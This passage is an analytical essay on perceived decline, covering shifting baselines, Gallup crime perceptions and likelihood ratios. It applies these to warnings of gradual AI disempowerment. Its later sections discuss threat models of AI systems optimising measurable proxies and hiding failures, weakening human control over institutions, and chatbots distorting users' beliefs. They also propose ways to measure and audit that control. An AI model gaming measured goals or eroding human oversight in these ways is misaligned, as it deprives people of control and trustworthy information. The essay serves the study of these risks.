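If this account is right, people asked about the same series of years should each see the decline begin at a different date, close to the start of their own experience. They should overstate the decline after that date and see little or none before it. If people had instead all absorbed the same story about a golden age, they would all place the start of the decline in the same calendar year. If they were generally forgetful, they would miss recent losses as well as old ones.

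Answers about morality match the first part of the prediction in both study 5b and Clearer Thinking's replication. Nobody can properly check the second part, because there is no full record of how kind people were in 1956 or 1996.

Fish stocks are more suitable because some have records. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* asked fishers of different ages about the same period, from 1970 onwards, and found that older fishers tended to see a greater relative decline. That fits the prediction, because the younger fishers had no memories of the first part of the period. But older fishers might also see a greater decline because their memories are older and more exaggerated. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking young fishers only about years before they started fishing, in a place with good records from that time. If they thought the stock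 had been stable when it was shrinking, their error could not come from memory. Nobody seems to have published such a test with logbooks.

Improvements would provide another test. People should underrate an improvement they have lived through, because they remember the earlier state too favourably, and be unaware of improvements from before their time. A teenager beside a restored river might assume it had always been clean. The study of environmental managers tested for such "lifting baselines" with questions about which species deserved priority for conservation, and found signs of them for only one species in six.

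It is also unclear which feature of memory makes the past look better. Fishers seem to give too much weight to their best days, whereas Mastroianni and Gilbert's explanation relies on bad impressions fading. Both effects make past catches look better, but they should have opposite effects on memories of something like flooding, where the most memorable years are the worst. If extremes dominate memory, people will remember past decades as wetter than they were, but if bad impressions fade, they will remember them as milder. Comparing people's memories with rainfall records could show which effect is stronger.

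In *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested for shifting baselines by comparing written records of wet and dry years in northern China between 1470 and 1900 with estimates from tree rings. If the record keepers judged each year against long-term conditions, their descriptions should match the tree rings best when researchers measure each year against the average for the whole period. If they judged by what they had lived through, the match should be better when researchers compare each year with only the preceding few decades.

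The match improved only slightly. Over the whole period, the rank correlation between the two records was 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The best moving standard, about 18 years long, raised it by 5 percent, to about 0.20. When Song and colleagues looked at two centuries at a time, the best standard averaged 33 years, roughly a generation, and the gain reached nearly 20 percent. They tried many lengths, and the best of many will usually do slightly better than the original by chance alone. Tree rings are also only a rough guide to rainfall, since their correlation with modern instrument readings was 0.35.

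Song and colleagues then simulated a society on a computer. Its members reproduced the pattern when they judged the weather against their own experience, but not when they judged it against a shared archive. This favours generational amnesia over a false story that everybody believes, at least as an explanation of these records. It does not show whether the Chinese writers also misremembered the weather of their own youth. Testing that would require diaries in which the same person described a drought at the time and again decades later.

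## How much a report of decline tells us

A 60-year-old fisher who says the catch has collapsed may be exaggerating, and a 20-year-old who has noticed little change may have missed most of the loss. How much either report should change our minds depends on how often people report a decline when it is real and how often they report one when it is not. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio for a report of decline. If the ratio is 1, the report is no evidence, and the further the ratio is above 1, the stronger the evidence that the decline is real.

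### Habitual complainers

Suppose, for illustration, that people report a decline 95 percent of the time when it is real and 85 percent of the time when it is not, and that before hearing from them we put the chance of a real decline at 30 percent. In 1,000 such situations, people would report 285 of the 300 real declines, and they would also report a decline in 595 of the 700 situations without one. Of those 880 reports, 285 would be true, or about 32 percent. Hearing a report would therefore raise our estimate of the chance of a real decline only from 30 percent to about 32.

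We learn more if the same people don't complain. They would stay silent in 15 of the 300 real declines and in 105 of the other 700 situations, so the chance of a real decline falls from 30 percent to 15 in 120, or about 12 percent. But they are rarely silent, so we would seldom get this evidence.

The same answers are quicker to work out with odds. A 30 percent chance means odds of 3 to 7. A complaint has a likelihood ratio of 95/85, or 1.12, so we multiply the 3 by 1.12 to get odds of 3.35 to 7, which is a 32 percent chance. Silence has a ratio of 5/15, or one third, so the odds become 1 to 7.

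A lack of reports is strong evidence against a decline only if people would normally notice one. Young fishers who never saw the earlier fish stocks, for example, would probably not report a decline from before their time, whether or not one had happened. The last row of the table shows a case like this.

| Kind of person (all probabilities assumed) | Reports a real decline | Reports a false one | 30% becomes, after a report | 30% becomes, after silence |
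|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual complainer | 95% | 85% | 32% | 12% |
| Discriminating witness | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |
| Someone who rarely notices | 20% | 10% | 46% | 28% |

### What makes a complaint worth more

A change in the number of people who complain is usually better evidence than the number itself. In every Gallup poll on the question, most Americans say that moral values are getting worse, so we should generally expect a majority to say so again whether or not they are. The long fall in social trust deserves more attention because people's answers have changed.

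A report of decline also tells us more if it is about something specific. The crime analyst Jeff Asher (2026), in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*, points out that Gallup asks about "crime" without defining it, so one person may be thinking of car break-ins and another of murder. The right answer can depend on which crimes are meant. In December 1972, 51 percent of Americans said there was more crime in their area than a year earlier. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Crimes and Crime Rates by Type of Offense* (2003), the national rate of violent crime had risen by 1 percent that year, but the rate of all recorded crime had fallen by 5 percent.

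First-hand experience of crime also affects whether people say it is rising. Lopez and Graham (2026), in *Perception and Reality*, analysed the answers of about 7,500 people whom Gallup surveyed between 2009 and 2021. Each additional type of crime that a household had suffered in the past year raised the odds that the respondent would say local crime was up by 56 percent. People's answers therefore contain some real information about crime. But someone whose car was stolen has learned little about whether thefts have become more common, because one household is a very small sample.

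Agreement is more informative when it comes from people with opposed interests. Suppose a factory's managers and its trade union both say that accidents have increased. The managers would rather deny it, so the two sides are unlikely to agree unless it is at least partly true. If we assume they would both say so 60 percent of the time when accidents had increased and 20 percent of the time when they had not, the likelihood ratio is 3. Their agreement then raises a starting probability of 30 percent to 56 percent, because the odds go from 3:7 to 9:7.

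Party loyalty creates opposed interests of this sort in the United States. The Marshall Project (2025) notes that Republicans were more likely to believe crime was rising under Barack Obama and Joe Biden than under George W. Bush or Donald Trump, and that the reverse was true of Democrats. By Asher's count, supporters of the president's party were less likely than supporters of the other party to report rising crime in 27 of the 32 years surveyed. A Democrat's report that crime was rising under Biden was therefore better evidence than a Republican's.

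Many complaints can be weak evidence if they share a source. If ten people each report a decline, each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and they formed their opinions independently, the combined ratio is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. That would raise the probability of a decline from 30 percent to 73 percent. If all ten got their opinion from the same news broadcast, their reports are hardly more evidence than one report would be.

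### Crime rose and then fell

Crime is a good test of whether people's reports follow the facts, because it rose for decades and then fell for decades while pollsters kept asking about it. The table compares the rate of violent crime that police recorded with answers to Gallup's surveys. Gallup asked people whether there was more crime in their area than a year earlier, and later added the same question about the country. It also asked whether there was anywhere within a mile of home where they would be afraid to walk alone at night.

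| Year | Violent crimes per 100,000 people | More crime in the country | More crime locally | Afraid to walk alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 200 | not asked | not asked | 34% |
| 1972 | 401 | not asked | 51% | 42% |
| 1981 | 594 | not asked | 54% | 45% |
| 1992 | 758 | 89% | 54% | 44% |
| 2001 | 505 | 41% | 26% | 30% |
| 2014 | 362 | 63% | 44% | 37% |
| 2019 | 381 | 64% | 43% | 37% |
| 2020 | 399 | 78% | 38% | 29% |
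| 2024 | 363 | 64% | 49% | 35% |
| 2025 | 328 | 49% | 30% | 31% |

The crime rates come from publications that are not perfectly comparable. The Census Bureau's table covers the years before 2000, and the FBI's *Crime in the United States by Volume and Rate per 100,000 Inhabitants* covers 2000 to 2019. The FBI table puts the 2019 rate at 367, but the Congressional Research Service's *Violent Crime Trends, 1990-2021* gives 381, apparently mostly because the newer figure uses a wider definition of rape. Asher's *How Many Violent Crimes Were Reported Nationally in 1967?* found that the FBI had also raised its figure for 2003 from 475.8 to 501.8 with little explanation. Revisions of this size don't affect the long rise and fall, but they could reverse the direction of a small change between two years.

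Police figures also leave out crimes that nobody reports. The recorded rate of violent crime was nearly five times as high in 1991 as in 1960, and some of that increase may reflect better reporting and record-keeping. But murders seldom go unrecorded, and the murder rate doubled between 1960 and 1980, so violent crime certainly did increase substantially.

The National Crime Victimization Survey provides a second measure of the fall in crime. It asks people about crimes they have experienced, including those they never reported to the police. In the survey, violent and property crime each fell by 71 percent between 1993 and 2022 (Pew Research Center, 2024). According to another Pew Research Center analysis, FBI data also show a fall in violent crime, but a smaller one, of nearly half.

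Violent crime fell by about a tenth from 2024 to 2025 on the victim survey's comparable figures, but someone looking for a trend could easily see a rise instead. Lopez and Graham give a rate of 23.3 violent crimes per 1,000 people for 2024, and The Good Men Project's *Violent, Property Crime Victimization Rates Fell in 2025, Federal Data Shows* gives 25.7 for 2025. These two rates aren't comparable, because the government had redesigned the questionnaire to help people remember more incidents. The figures it published for comparison imply a rate of 28.7 in 2024.

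### When people were right

People noticed the long rise in crime. In January 1981, 54 percent said there was more crime in their area and only 8 percent said there was less. The share afraid to walk alone at night grew from 31 percent in 1967 to 48 percent in 1982.

This makes the question about walking alone look more reliable than it does in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, where Alexander compares only the 1960s with the present. His estimate that violent crime has risen two and a half times is roughly right if we start from 1960. But Gallup first asked the question in 1965, when violent crime had already increased. From then to 2025, the recorded rate rose by 64 percent, while the murder rate fell from 5.1 to 4.1 per 100,000. Fear rose and fell in between, so people's answers responded to crime, even if suburban life also affected them.

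During the 1990s people were wrong about the direction of crime, but they noticed a change. In 1993, 87 percent said that crime had risen, although it was already falling. By 2001 only 41 percent said that it had risen. President Bush's exceptional popularity may have lowered the 2001 figure, since the survey took place a month after the September 11 attacks. Lopez and Graham found that people who approved of the president had 55 percent lower odds of saying that national crime was up, although some may have approved of him because they thought crime was falling.

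Violent crime in the United States fell in most years from 2002 to 2019 and ended about a quarter lower, yet in every survey from that period at least 53 percent of Americans said it had risen over the past year. This is the best evidence that Americans report rising crime out of habit.

The murder rate then rose by about 31 percent in 2020, and Americans reported the deterioration when asked about the country but not when asked about where they lived. The share who saw more crime in the country rose from 64 to 78 percent, while the share who saw more in their own area fell from 43 to 38 percent. Fewer people were afraid to walk alone, too.

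People could hardly have noticed the rise in murders where they lived. The murder rate in 2019 was 5 per 100,000, so a rise of 31 percent meant between one and two extra deaths a year in a town of 100,000 people. First-hand knowledge is useful for judging common events such as car theft, but for rare ones such as murder people have to rely on statistics and the news. The pandemic also kept many people at home at night, which may have made their neighbourhoods seem safer.

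Americans' answers about crime have recently become more accurate. Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025) reports that the share who saw crime rising nationally fell from 77 percent in 2023 to 49 percent in 2025. The Good Men Project's *Americans Increasingly See Crime Declining, but Fears of Scams Persist, Survey Finds* puts it at 46 percent in 2026. Still, nearly half of Americans said in 2025 that crime had risen, though violent crime fell that year. USAFacts' *Is crime in the US going up or down?* (2026) puts the fall at 9.7 percent. The Good Men Project puts it at 9.3 percent and calls it the largest since national estimates began in 1936.

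Part of this improvement is political. By Asher's figures, the share of Republicans who thought crime was rising fell from 90 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 29 to 45 percent. Democrats therefore became less accurate as crime fell. But a change of president can't explain the 13-point drop in the national figure between 2023 and 2024, because Biden was in office in both years, so that drop is better evidence that people had noticed the fall in crime.

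### Did local answers do better?

People are much less gloomy about crime near home than about crime in the country as a whole, an instance of the optimism gap. In Gallup's *Exploring the Local Positivity Bias in Crime Perceptions*, the share of people who call crime very or extremely serious has averaged 43 percentage points higher for the nation than for their own area since 2000. When crime is falling, a less gloomy answer is more likely to be right. In 1998, 48 percent correctly said there was less crime in their area, and 31 percent said there was more.

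But a less gloomy answer is not necessarily a better guide to whether crime has risen or fallen. To compare the two questions, we can sort Gallup's surveys up to 2020 by whether the recorded rate of violent crime rose or fell in the year of the survey, or in the previous year for surveys taken between January and March.

| Question | Average share saying "more" when violent crime rose | Average share when it fell | Likelihood ratio |
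|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in the country, 1989–2020 | 76% (8 surveys) | 63% (19 surveys) | 1.2 |
| Crime in one's area, 1972–2020 | 48% (13 surveys) | 41% (19 surveys) | 1.2 |

The ratios are about the same, and not much higher than the 1.12 assumed for habitual complainers. If we thought there was a 30 percent chance that violent crime had risen, hearing one randomly chosen American say it had would move us to 33 or 34 percent, whichever question we asked. Local answers were less pessimistic, but they were no better evidence of whether crime had risen. The comparison is slightly unfair to the local answers, because someone can be right about her own town when the national trend goes the other way, but those differences should mostly cancel out in a national sample.

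Changes in the answers were much more informative. The share of people who said crime was rising in the country jumped by seven points or more from one survey to the next five times before 2021. Violent crime rose in seven of the years for which Gallup had an earlier survey to compare, and three of the jumps (2005, 2015 and 2020) came in those years. The other two (2002 and 2009) came in the 19 years when it fell. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3/7 divided by 2/19, or about 4, which would raise the probability that violent crime had risen from 30 percent to 64 percent. Five jumps are too few for a precise estimate, and one more false alarm would have lowered the ratio to 2.7. Still, a sudden increase in complaints about crime seems to deserve far more attention than the usual level of complaints.

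### Two opposite errors

A widespread belief in decline does not prove that a decline has happened. In 2010, 66 percent of Americans thought that crime had risen over the past year, but the rate of violent crime had fallen by 6 percent.

The opposite error is to take people's bias as proof that nothing has got worse. Americans are often wrong when they say that crime is rising, but anyone who dismissed them for that reason in the 1970s would have missed a great increase in violence. A habit of complaining lowers the likelihood ratio towards 1, and at 1 a complaint doesn't change our estimate of whether things have got worse. A complaint would be evidence against a decline only if people complained less often when things were getting worse than when they were not. That could conceivably happen if standards dropped very quickly, as Moynihan feared, but a general tendency to complain would not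 cause it.

Alexander leans the other way. After years of reading research on biases, he assumes that when a researcher finds that ordinary people are wrong about their most basic beliefs, the researcher has probably misunderstood them. That rule would have worked well for beliefs about crime in 1981 but badly in 2010. It gives us a reason to check what people meant by their answers, but we still need to measure what they were talking about.

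### What finding a bias can prove

In philosophy, a debunking argument attacks a belief by discrediting its source. Suppose a mother thinks her son has a fever because the thermometer reads 39 degrees, then finds that it reads 39 degrees for everyone. This removes her reason for thinking he has a fever without showing that he doesn't have one. If she put the chance of a fever at 30 percent before taking his temperature, she should go back to 30 percent until she can check with another thermometer.

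The same reasoning applies to public opinion. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that morality has declined, then sees a poll in which people say it has. She assumes the respondents are discriminating witnesses, with a likelihood ratio of 3, and raises her estimate to 56 percent. If she then learns that they are habitual complainers, with a ratio of 1.12, she should lower her estimate to 32 percent. Lowering it to 5 percent would mean treating a flaw in the evidence for decline as evidence against it.

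To go below 30 percent, she needs evidence independent of the discredited belief, such as repeated ratings of behaviour or experiments on cooperation. A reader who accepts Mastroianni and Gilbert's account of memory and news but doubts those measurements should conclude that the public's belief is poor evidence and remain unsure whether people have become less kind.

A debunking argument also has to show that the belief's source is unreliable. Showing that the belief has a psychological cause isn't enough, because accurate beliefs have causes too. Lopez and Graham found that people in counties with more property crime were more likely to say that crime was rising. Actual crime was partly the right cause for their answers, though they may have confused a high level of crime with an increase. The test of reliability is whether the same cause would have produced the same belief if crime had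 been falling.

The same objection applies to beliefs that nothing has changed. If a young fisher says that a species of shark has always been rare, we can point out that he never saw the sea before heavy fishing began. That objection removes most of the value of his testimony, but it does not prove that the species was once common there.

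## What this means for claims of unnoticed decline caused by AI

Some researchers who study AI risk warn of a loss so gradual that people might never agree it had happened. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described a world that grows richer while its people lose the ability to steer it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that steady improvements in AI could have this result even if no AI system tried to seize power.

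People report declines that have not happened, which could be a reason to dismiss the warning that AI is causing an unnoticed decline. But they also overlook real declines, so the warning could still deserve to be taken seriously.

### What would decline

Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. It is easier to measure whether reported crime has fallen than whether the police have prevented crime, and easier to persuade a voter than to help her work out whom to support. Trial and error works well for easily measured goals, because a system can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that win votes. Machine learning, in which programs improve by trial and error, makes this method much more powerful. Christiano fears that society will therefore increasingly get what it measures instead of what it wants.

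Suppose a city rewards its police for reducing complaints. At first they catch more burglars, and complaints fall. Later they find it easier to hide their failures and discourage people from complaining. Officials notice and choose a better measure. Christiano expects such corrections to work for a while, until the system becomes too complex for people to correct without help from other AI systems, which also pursue something measurable.

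Kulveit and colleagues focus more on why institutions serve people at all. People control institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people, since governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need staff. If AI can do the work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less to bargain with. These losses of power could also reinforce each other, because companies can use the profits from replacing workers to influence laws and public opinion.

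These accounts describe three different losses:

| What would decline | Example | Why people might not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Human influence over institutions | Elected officials approve recommendations that they cannot assess | Elections continue as before |
| People's grip on reality | More people act on false beliefs that a chatbot has confirmed | The beliefs seem true to the people who hold them |
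| The fit between institutions and people's needs | Recorded crime falls but actual crime does not | The published figures improve |

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. Prosperity could hide relative disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 units while the share that people control falls from 100 to 30 percent. They now control 300 units, so they are three times as rich but have lost control of most of the economy. Surveys about household finances would record only the increase in wealth.

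People's standards could change too. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls the loss of human influence over culture "self-concealing", because culture shapes the preferences by which people judge it. If AI gradually changed what people wanted, they might see nothing to object to. A more speculative paper set around 2049, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), suggests that visible emergencies would take up governments' attention while slower losses continued.

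Shifting baselines might contribute less than one would expect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" means gradual compared with a sudden takeover. If the loss took ten years, most adults would remember how things were before. But this memory can fade faster in an organisation than in a society. If 10 percent of an office's remaining original staff leave each year, only about 35 percent will still be there after ten years, and few of their colleagues will know how the office made decisions before it used AI.

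"Unnoticed" is also too strong a word for the decline Christiano predicts. He expects many people to have "a vague sense that something has gone wrong", and some to push for reforms that miss the real problem, though he thinks there may be no moment when everyone recognises the failure.

### "People always think things are getting worse"

The simplest argument for dismissing the warning has three premises:

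1. In nearly every survey, most people say that morality is getting worse.
2. Such beliefs are often wrong, as they have been about crime and poverty.
3. The warning about AI is another claim that things are getting worse.

It concludes that the warning deserves as little weight as the other complaints.

The third premise conflates two kinds of claim. People who tell a pollster that others have become less kind are comparing the present with a past they may misremember. Christiano and Kulveit make a forecast and support it with a proposed mechanism. Fading memories have no bearing on whether a government that no longer needed taxpayers would still look after them.

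A sceptic could reply that the mechanism just expresses the same gloom in a more sophisticated way. Nordau also proposed a mechanism when he blamed railways and newspapers for exhausting people's nerves. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) shows that people have repeatedly become alarmed about new technologies, including novels, radio and smartphones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Technology in Context* describes Orben's example of an eighteenth-century scare about "reading addiction", in which people feared that the young would copy the risky behaviour in books such as *Gulliver's Travels*. Orben adds that researchers start again with each new technology, and that much of the money spent on this research achieves little.

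This record is more relevant than polls about morality, and it gives good reason for caution about the next alarm. But it is hard to say how much caution, because people tend to remember a warning as a panic only if it proved wrong. Scientists who warned in the 1920s about lead in petrol were right, so their warning isn't usually listed with those about novels. The harms also differ. A young man addicted to novels could still vote, and his employer still needed him, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that people's votes and work will lose their importance.

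Critics of the mechanism itself have stronger objections. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that if AI did all the work, the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages. A small group of people might then become extremely powerful, but the leaders of the main countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and they could ask truthful AI systems to warn them if they were losing it. The post's rough guess is that a scenario in which everyone loses power even though AI reliably does what its makers intend is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

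If that is right, Kulveit and colleagues have overstated the danger to humanity as a whole, but most people would still lose influence because they would be outside the small group.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down. He expects people to organise against AI, as English textile workers did by breaking machines in 1811–1812 and screenwriters did by demanding rules on its use in 2023. The result could be open conflict, or quite different outcomes in different countries. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the same companies and governments that replace people can also weaken their resistance. Jedlička's examples show that people notice when a machine threatens their jobs, but they do not settle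 whether resistance would succeed, and he concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived.

So these objections are much stronger than the observation that people always complain. Someone who believes the warning because of the argument about taxpayers and workers can set aside the biases that make the public pessimistic, but she has to answer the objection about who owns the capital.

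### "If it were happening, people would say so"

The bias towards seeing decline can also support a more reassuring argument:

1. People report declines even when there are none.
2. People who complain so readily would certainly report a real decline.
3. If human influence were slipping away, we would therefore hear about it.

A real loss might hardly change poll results, which is a problem for the conclusion. Suppose 75 percent of people ordinarily say that the country is getting worse. Human influence then starts to decline, and one person in ten notices. If those people are spread evenly through the population, three quarters of them already said the country was getting worse, so the total rises only from 75 to 77.5 percent. That increase is within the normal sampling error for a poll of a thousand people.

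The second premise is doubtful too. People who complain about rude drivers may still miss a fall in the share of official decisions that a citizen could get reversed, because hardly anyone tracks that share.

This argument works better for some losses than for others. *Memetic Capture* accepts that people could in principle recognise economic and political disempowerment, but not cultural disempowerment. Someone who loses her job to a machine will know it, but she may not know if her representatives have stopped reading the bills they vote on.

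Jedlička cites surveys by Pew, YouGov and others as evidence that the public has conflicting views about what AI will do to jobs, trust and government. Such surveys mostly record expectations. They show that people have thought about possible harms, but these expectations may influence what people report later. Someone who expects AI to weaken her friendships may later report that it has, whether or not they have changed.

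Some evidence from real conversations suggests that people may like the interactions that harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, looking for those that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But when users rated conversations, they gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with a moderate or severe risk.

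Some of these users later expressed regret about sending messages that the chatbot wrote for them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". So the harm was detectable, but the users' immediate approval did not reveal it.

In the conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The mix of users who gave ratings may have changed, or people may have started to trust AI more. The trend is a reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that AI is damaging the public's grip on reality.

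### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

In early 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether programmers can tell how AI affects their own work (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks from software projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

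Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers thought AI had made them faster, and on average they overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points. For example, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and a typical developer thought it had taken about 80.

The experiment is evidence that people don't always report a loss. The developers were skilled, knew the work well, and were judging something that had just happened to them, yet they mistook a loss for a gain. But the experiment was small, and losing time on a task is very different from losing influence over a government.

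The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for the original developers and 4 percent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks developers probably do work faster with AI now.

METR doesn't trust these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

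For example, a developer might have ten tasks. Eight take ten hours each with or without AI, and the other two take twenty hours each without it and two hours each with it. If she submits only the first eight to the experiment, the measured time saving will be zero. Over all ten, AI would cut her work from 120 hours to 84, a saving of 30 percent.

The same problem would affect any attempt to measure a gradual loss of skill. Researchers need people who still work without AI, and METR found within about a year that such people were becoming hard to recruit. Unless someone records how well people work without AI while they are still willing to do so, later researchers will have no baseline.

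People's own estimates can't easily make up for the missing evidence. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI had made her about three times as fast and had raised the value of her work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Respondents estimated that the factor for value had been 1.3 in March 2025, during the period when METR's experiment found that AI slowed developers down. The two results don't strictly conflict, because they concern different people and value is not the same as speed. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier mistake.

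### "Only measurements count"

Habitual complaints have a likelihood ratio close to 1, which might suggest ignoring what people say about AI and looking only at external measures. METR's study appears to support this, since the developers' reports were wrong and the measured times were right.

Some reports of decline are much more informative than others. Suppose a benefits officer says that she could cancel the computer's decisions herself until last March, but now has to ask the software supplier. An inspector can check her report because it gives a specific change and a date, so it deserves more weight than a general complaint that machines are taking over.

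Reports can also be informative because of who makes them. Several employees of Anthropic, which sells Claude, worked on the study that found users approving of risky conversations. A company has little reason to exaggerate harm from its own product but might have a reason to play it down, so the finding that severe cases are rare needs an independent check more than the finding that they exist.

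Christiano's theory is also a problem for anyone who relies only on measurements. If he is right, powerful systems will improve the official figures without improving what those figures are supposed to represent. The police in the earlier example could report less crime every year even if crime wasn't falling, and someone would have to ask residents whether they had been robbed to find out.

Asking people whether they feel safe would be a poor test, because Christiano expects law enforcement to increase their reported sense of security. A victim survey that asks about particular events is harder to influence. Even then, a gap between police records and victim surveys could have an innocent cause, since American figures differed in this way long before modern AI.

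### When no observation would count against the claim

A claim about hidden decline can become impossible to test. A believer can say that contented people haven't noticed their loss of influence because they are prosperous, and that angry people have begun to sense it. People's mood is not evidence for the claim if both contentment and anger would count in its favour.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related criticism of the theory that a superintelligent AI will suddenly kill everyone. They object that a theory cannot be tested if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. They have an interest in the dispute, because they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. But the same standard is fair for claims of gradual decline, which should be easier to test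 than claims of sudden catastrophe because a gradual process has intermediate stages.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if disempowerment is gradual, people can study it as it develops and respond better than they could today, so it may be sensible to leave much of the work until later. This is persuasive only if somebody detects the loss while people can still reverse it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in military systems, small reductions in human control might go undetected until people had given up their authority. It suggests tracking the same systems over time to detect such changes earlier.

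A loss that people cannot feel may still be measurable. Nobody feels a slow rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide, but instruments record it. Even if *Memetic Capture* is right that people would not experience cultural change as a loss, researchers could still compare what people wanted in 2026 with what they wanted in 2046. They would then have to judge whether AI caused the change and whether it was for the worse.

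The versions of the claim differ in how close they come to naming something measurable:

| Claim | Possible measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Official figures improve while conditions do not | The gap between police records and victim surveys | Reporting habits also change |
| AI takes over economic decisions | The share of major company decisions that AI makes | Companies would have to disclose it |
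| Chatbots distort people's beliefs | The share of conversations with a serious risk | The companies hold the data |
| AI changes what people value | Answers to the same questions about values over decades | Values also change for other reasons |
| Humanity permanently loses its influence | None yet | Nobody can observe permanence in advance |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows why the last claim is hard to make precise. It represents effective human influence as a number between 0 and 1, but only as a shorthand, with no way of calculating it. The number doesn't show how influence is divided among people or which decisions they can still contest. A society where one person decided everything and one where everyone had an equal vote might both score highly.

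*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humanity has no central authority and no explicit goals. This means researchers cannot check humanity's control as they would a pilot's, by seeing whether the aircraft goes where she steers it. The paper therefore defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and change its own goals. This definition is sensible, but the capacity is difficult to observe. Researchers will probably have to measure control in particular institutions and accept that the results do not add up to a measure for humanity as a whole.

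### What researchers could track

**Having a say in government.** Pollsters have long asked people whether they have any say in what their government does. These surveys began before modern AI, so a sharp break from the earlier trend would stand out. But the answers measure how much influence people think they have, and they probably also depend on whether the respondent's party is in power, as answers about morality do. A government could raise the score without giving anyone more influence, for example by using a chatbot to send every citizen a thoughtful reply. It would help to also ask about events, such as whether the respondent challenged an official decision in the past year and whether the decision changed.

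To measure skill without AI, researchers could give accountants, doctors or programmers the same tasks every few years and forbid them to use AI. METR has suggested shorter experiments with higher pay, and tasks chosen by the researchers, which would make it harder for participants to avoid the work they most dislike doing without AI.

A fall in the scores would not necessarily mean that people had lost influence. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone with GPS who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but is no less able to act on her values. The most important skills to test are those that people need to supervise AI. It matters little if an accountant can no longer add up a long column of figures, but she can't usefully check accounts that an AI system has prepared if she can't find a serious error in them.

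Appeal statistics are a poor guide to how much control people have over an AI system's decisions. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions about benefits, claimants appeal against 50, and officials overturn 20. That is 2 percent of all the decisions, or 40 percent of those appealed. Neither figure measures how many of the 1,000 officials could have overturned. If officials overturned fewer next year, the system might have improved, or officials might have stopped checking.

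An inspector could find out more by choosing decisions at random, ordering officials to reverse them, and counting how many reversals took effect within a month. She would restore the correct decisions afterwards. The sample would need to be fairly large, because if 1 percent of decisions could not be reversed, a sample of 100 would miss the problem 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a sample of 300 about 5 percent.

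This test would count a parking fine and a decision to shut down a power station equally, unless the inspector weighted them by importance. It can't cover decisions whose effects are immediate, such as a military strike. It also shows only that officials can reverse a decision when told to, and they may never recognise which decisions they ought to reverse. The inspector could test that separately by planting errors and counting how many the officials find.

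*Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that humanity has survived many failures because its parts did not all fail in the same way. Researchers could therefore record how many public bodies rely on the same AI model. If twenty agencies use separate systems, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a serious fault in a given year, all twenty are practically certain not to fail together. If they all use one system, there is a 5 percent chance that they will all face a serious fault together. Counting suppliers would miss similarities between systems from different suppliers, such as shared training data.

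None of these measures shows how much decision-making people should hand over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues themselves want researchers to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to reliable AI could give people more of what they want. A city that lets a computer time its traffic lights has not obviously lost anything, particularly if its council can switch the computer off. So the share of decisions people can reverse seems a better measure of lost influence than the share AI makes.

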